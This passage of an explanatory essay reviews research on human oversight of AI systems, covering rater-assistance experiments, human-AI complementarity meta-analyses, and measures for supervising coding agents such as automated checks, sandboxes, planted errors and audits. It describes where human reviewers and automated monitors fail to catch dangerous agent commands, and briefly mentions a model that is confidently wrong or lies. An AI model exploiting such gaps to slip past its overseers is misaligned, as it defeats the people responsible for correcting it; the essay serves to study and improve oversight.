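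Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help, and only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy on these sentences. It showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was correct, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A short debate, with one argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt.

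At about 15 ratings an hour and six ratings per sentence, the best arrangement would take some 120 hours for the 280 sentences, to get 69 more right than the AI alone. Showing evidence also helped less as raters gained experience. By the last round it made no significant difference, and showing verdicts with confidence lowered accuracy. Unaided individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set between the first round and the last. Practice therefore improved accuracy more than most forms of assistance did, at least on a task that people can learn.

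Dividing cases by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published figures imply that the AI rated about 125 of the 1,638 unchecked sentences wrongly, which is three quarters of all the errors left in the best arrangement. The method would not protect against a model that was confidently wrong about something important, or one that lied.

The gains also shrink on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on exam questions, long stories, fact-checking and detecting deception. Dividing cases between people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions these were.

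Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where its answer was uncertain. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from adopting the model's correct answers. On questions the model had got wrong, the improvement was small enough to be chance.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people only the parts where the model's confidence was low. This helped with long stories, but it produced no correct answers on the deception questions. The model had probably split those questions into parts about what the conversation covered, with none about whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

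### When does a person add anything?

In most of the experiments pooled in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's advice. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

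Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments with the same design in which people and an AI together did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people are better at telling when to overrule the AI on tasks they are good at themselves.

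Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a newer synthesis that covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. It isn't clearly different from the 0.23 in the earlier analysis.

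This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. That doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors, because anything that makes people follow a mostly correct AI will improve their average performance. Human-AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check more, so they too were overseeing more AI work than they could read.

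As models improve, more tasks will move from the bird pattern to the hotel pattern, because an overseer who corrects mistakes will also change some right answers, and a better AI gives more right answers that could be changed. The figures in the table are for 1,000 answers in which a person corrects half of the AI's errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers the person can spoil before doing net harm |
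|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125 | 125 of 750 (17%) |
| 90% | 50 | 50 of 900 (6%) |
| 99% | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

When an AI is 99% accurate, even a careful person would find it hard to help by overruling it. The person could help by asking for a second check, because a false alarm would then only waste time. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight, whose purpose is often to prevent a few very harmful errors. Correcting five errors could outweigh spoiling ten right answers if one of the five would have deleted a database.

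In 2026, some researchers who had worked on this at Google DeepMind left to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first goal is to build better judges of AI behaviour, whether people, AI systems or combinations of both. The founders expect that, for many years, people will keep some strengths that AI lacks. They think research neglects these strengths because it mostly uses language models in place of human judges, which is cheaper and faster. They also argue that trusted people add a layer of defence whose errors differ from the AI's.

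This last argument holds even if people are worse than the AI at catching flaws. If an AI check misses 5% of flaws and a person catches 30% of those, only 3.5% get through. But the person has to review work that the AI has passed, a step that dividing cases by confidence avoids, and has to make different mistakes from the AI. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had let through. How much Sampura's approach can achieve will depend on finding tasks on which people catch far more than that.

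### What has been tried with agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose many of these measures to the companies that build agents and those that use them. They argue for combining several, because each addresses a different cause of poor oversight. Some measures, such as breaks, planted errors and audits, don't depend on overseers noticing that their own judgement has slipped. This is an advantage because people can rarely tell when they have missed something.

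Their paper has no experiments of its own, and most of the evidence comes from work without agents.

| Proposal | Tests with AI agents | Tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | None known | Helped when the AI was wrong |
| Setting rules for what the agent may do alone | Fewer prompts, no better protection | – |
| Automated checks before human review | Blocked far more dangerous commands than people did | – |
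| Clearer interfaces | Faster, but no more accurate | Mixed |
| Planted errors | Used to measure detection only | More targets found, sometimes with more false alarms |
| Breaks and rotation | None known | Depends on pace |
| Regular practice without AI | None known | Little direct evidence |
| Keeping overseers separate from people who benefit from approval | None known | – |

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the overseers. Review times that shrink while approvals stay the same, or that don't grow when the work gets harder, may be a sign that someone has stopped reading. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it. If a company rewards long reviews, for example, reviewers may leave the window open without reading.

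Separating the roles of developer and reviewer looks promising because a developer who wants the agent's feature finished today has an incentive to approve the code. Rest and better interfaces don't remove that incentive. An independent reviewer wouldn't have it, but would have to learn what the developer already knows about the task.

### Relying less on people noticing

These results could also mean that effort is better spent on protections that rely less on human attention. An agent in a sandbox, an environment with no access to live systems, can do little damage whether or not anyone is watching. Backups make many mistakes easy to reverse. Automated checks aren't affected by fatigue, and Anthropic's were much better than people at stopping dangerous commands. For ordinary coding, there is a good case for adding these protections before trying to make the developer more alert.

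Even with backups and sandboxes, people have to decide what an agent may reach and which losses are acceptable. Backups can't recall an email, a payment or a leaked password, and an agent confined to a sandbox can't do work that needs access to the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, but argue that nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail. Users are also a better source than any automated check on what they have consented to.

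Setting limits is a better job for a person than answering prompts, because a specialist can do it once, when rested, and ask colleagues to review the result. But people may postpone the decision, as most of Yan's participants did.

Auditing the automated checks is harder. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check, like Anthropic's, lets through 11% of the harmful ones, about one approved action in 9,000 is harmful. An auditor would need to read about 27,000 randomly chosen approved actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Planting 100 dangerous commands would be far quicker and would measure the check's catch rate to within about six percentage points, but only for the kinds of danger someone thought to plant.
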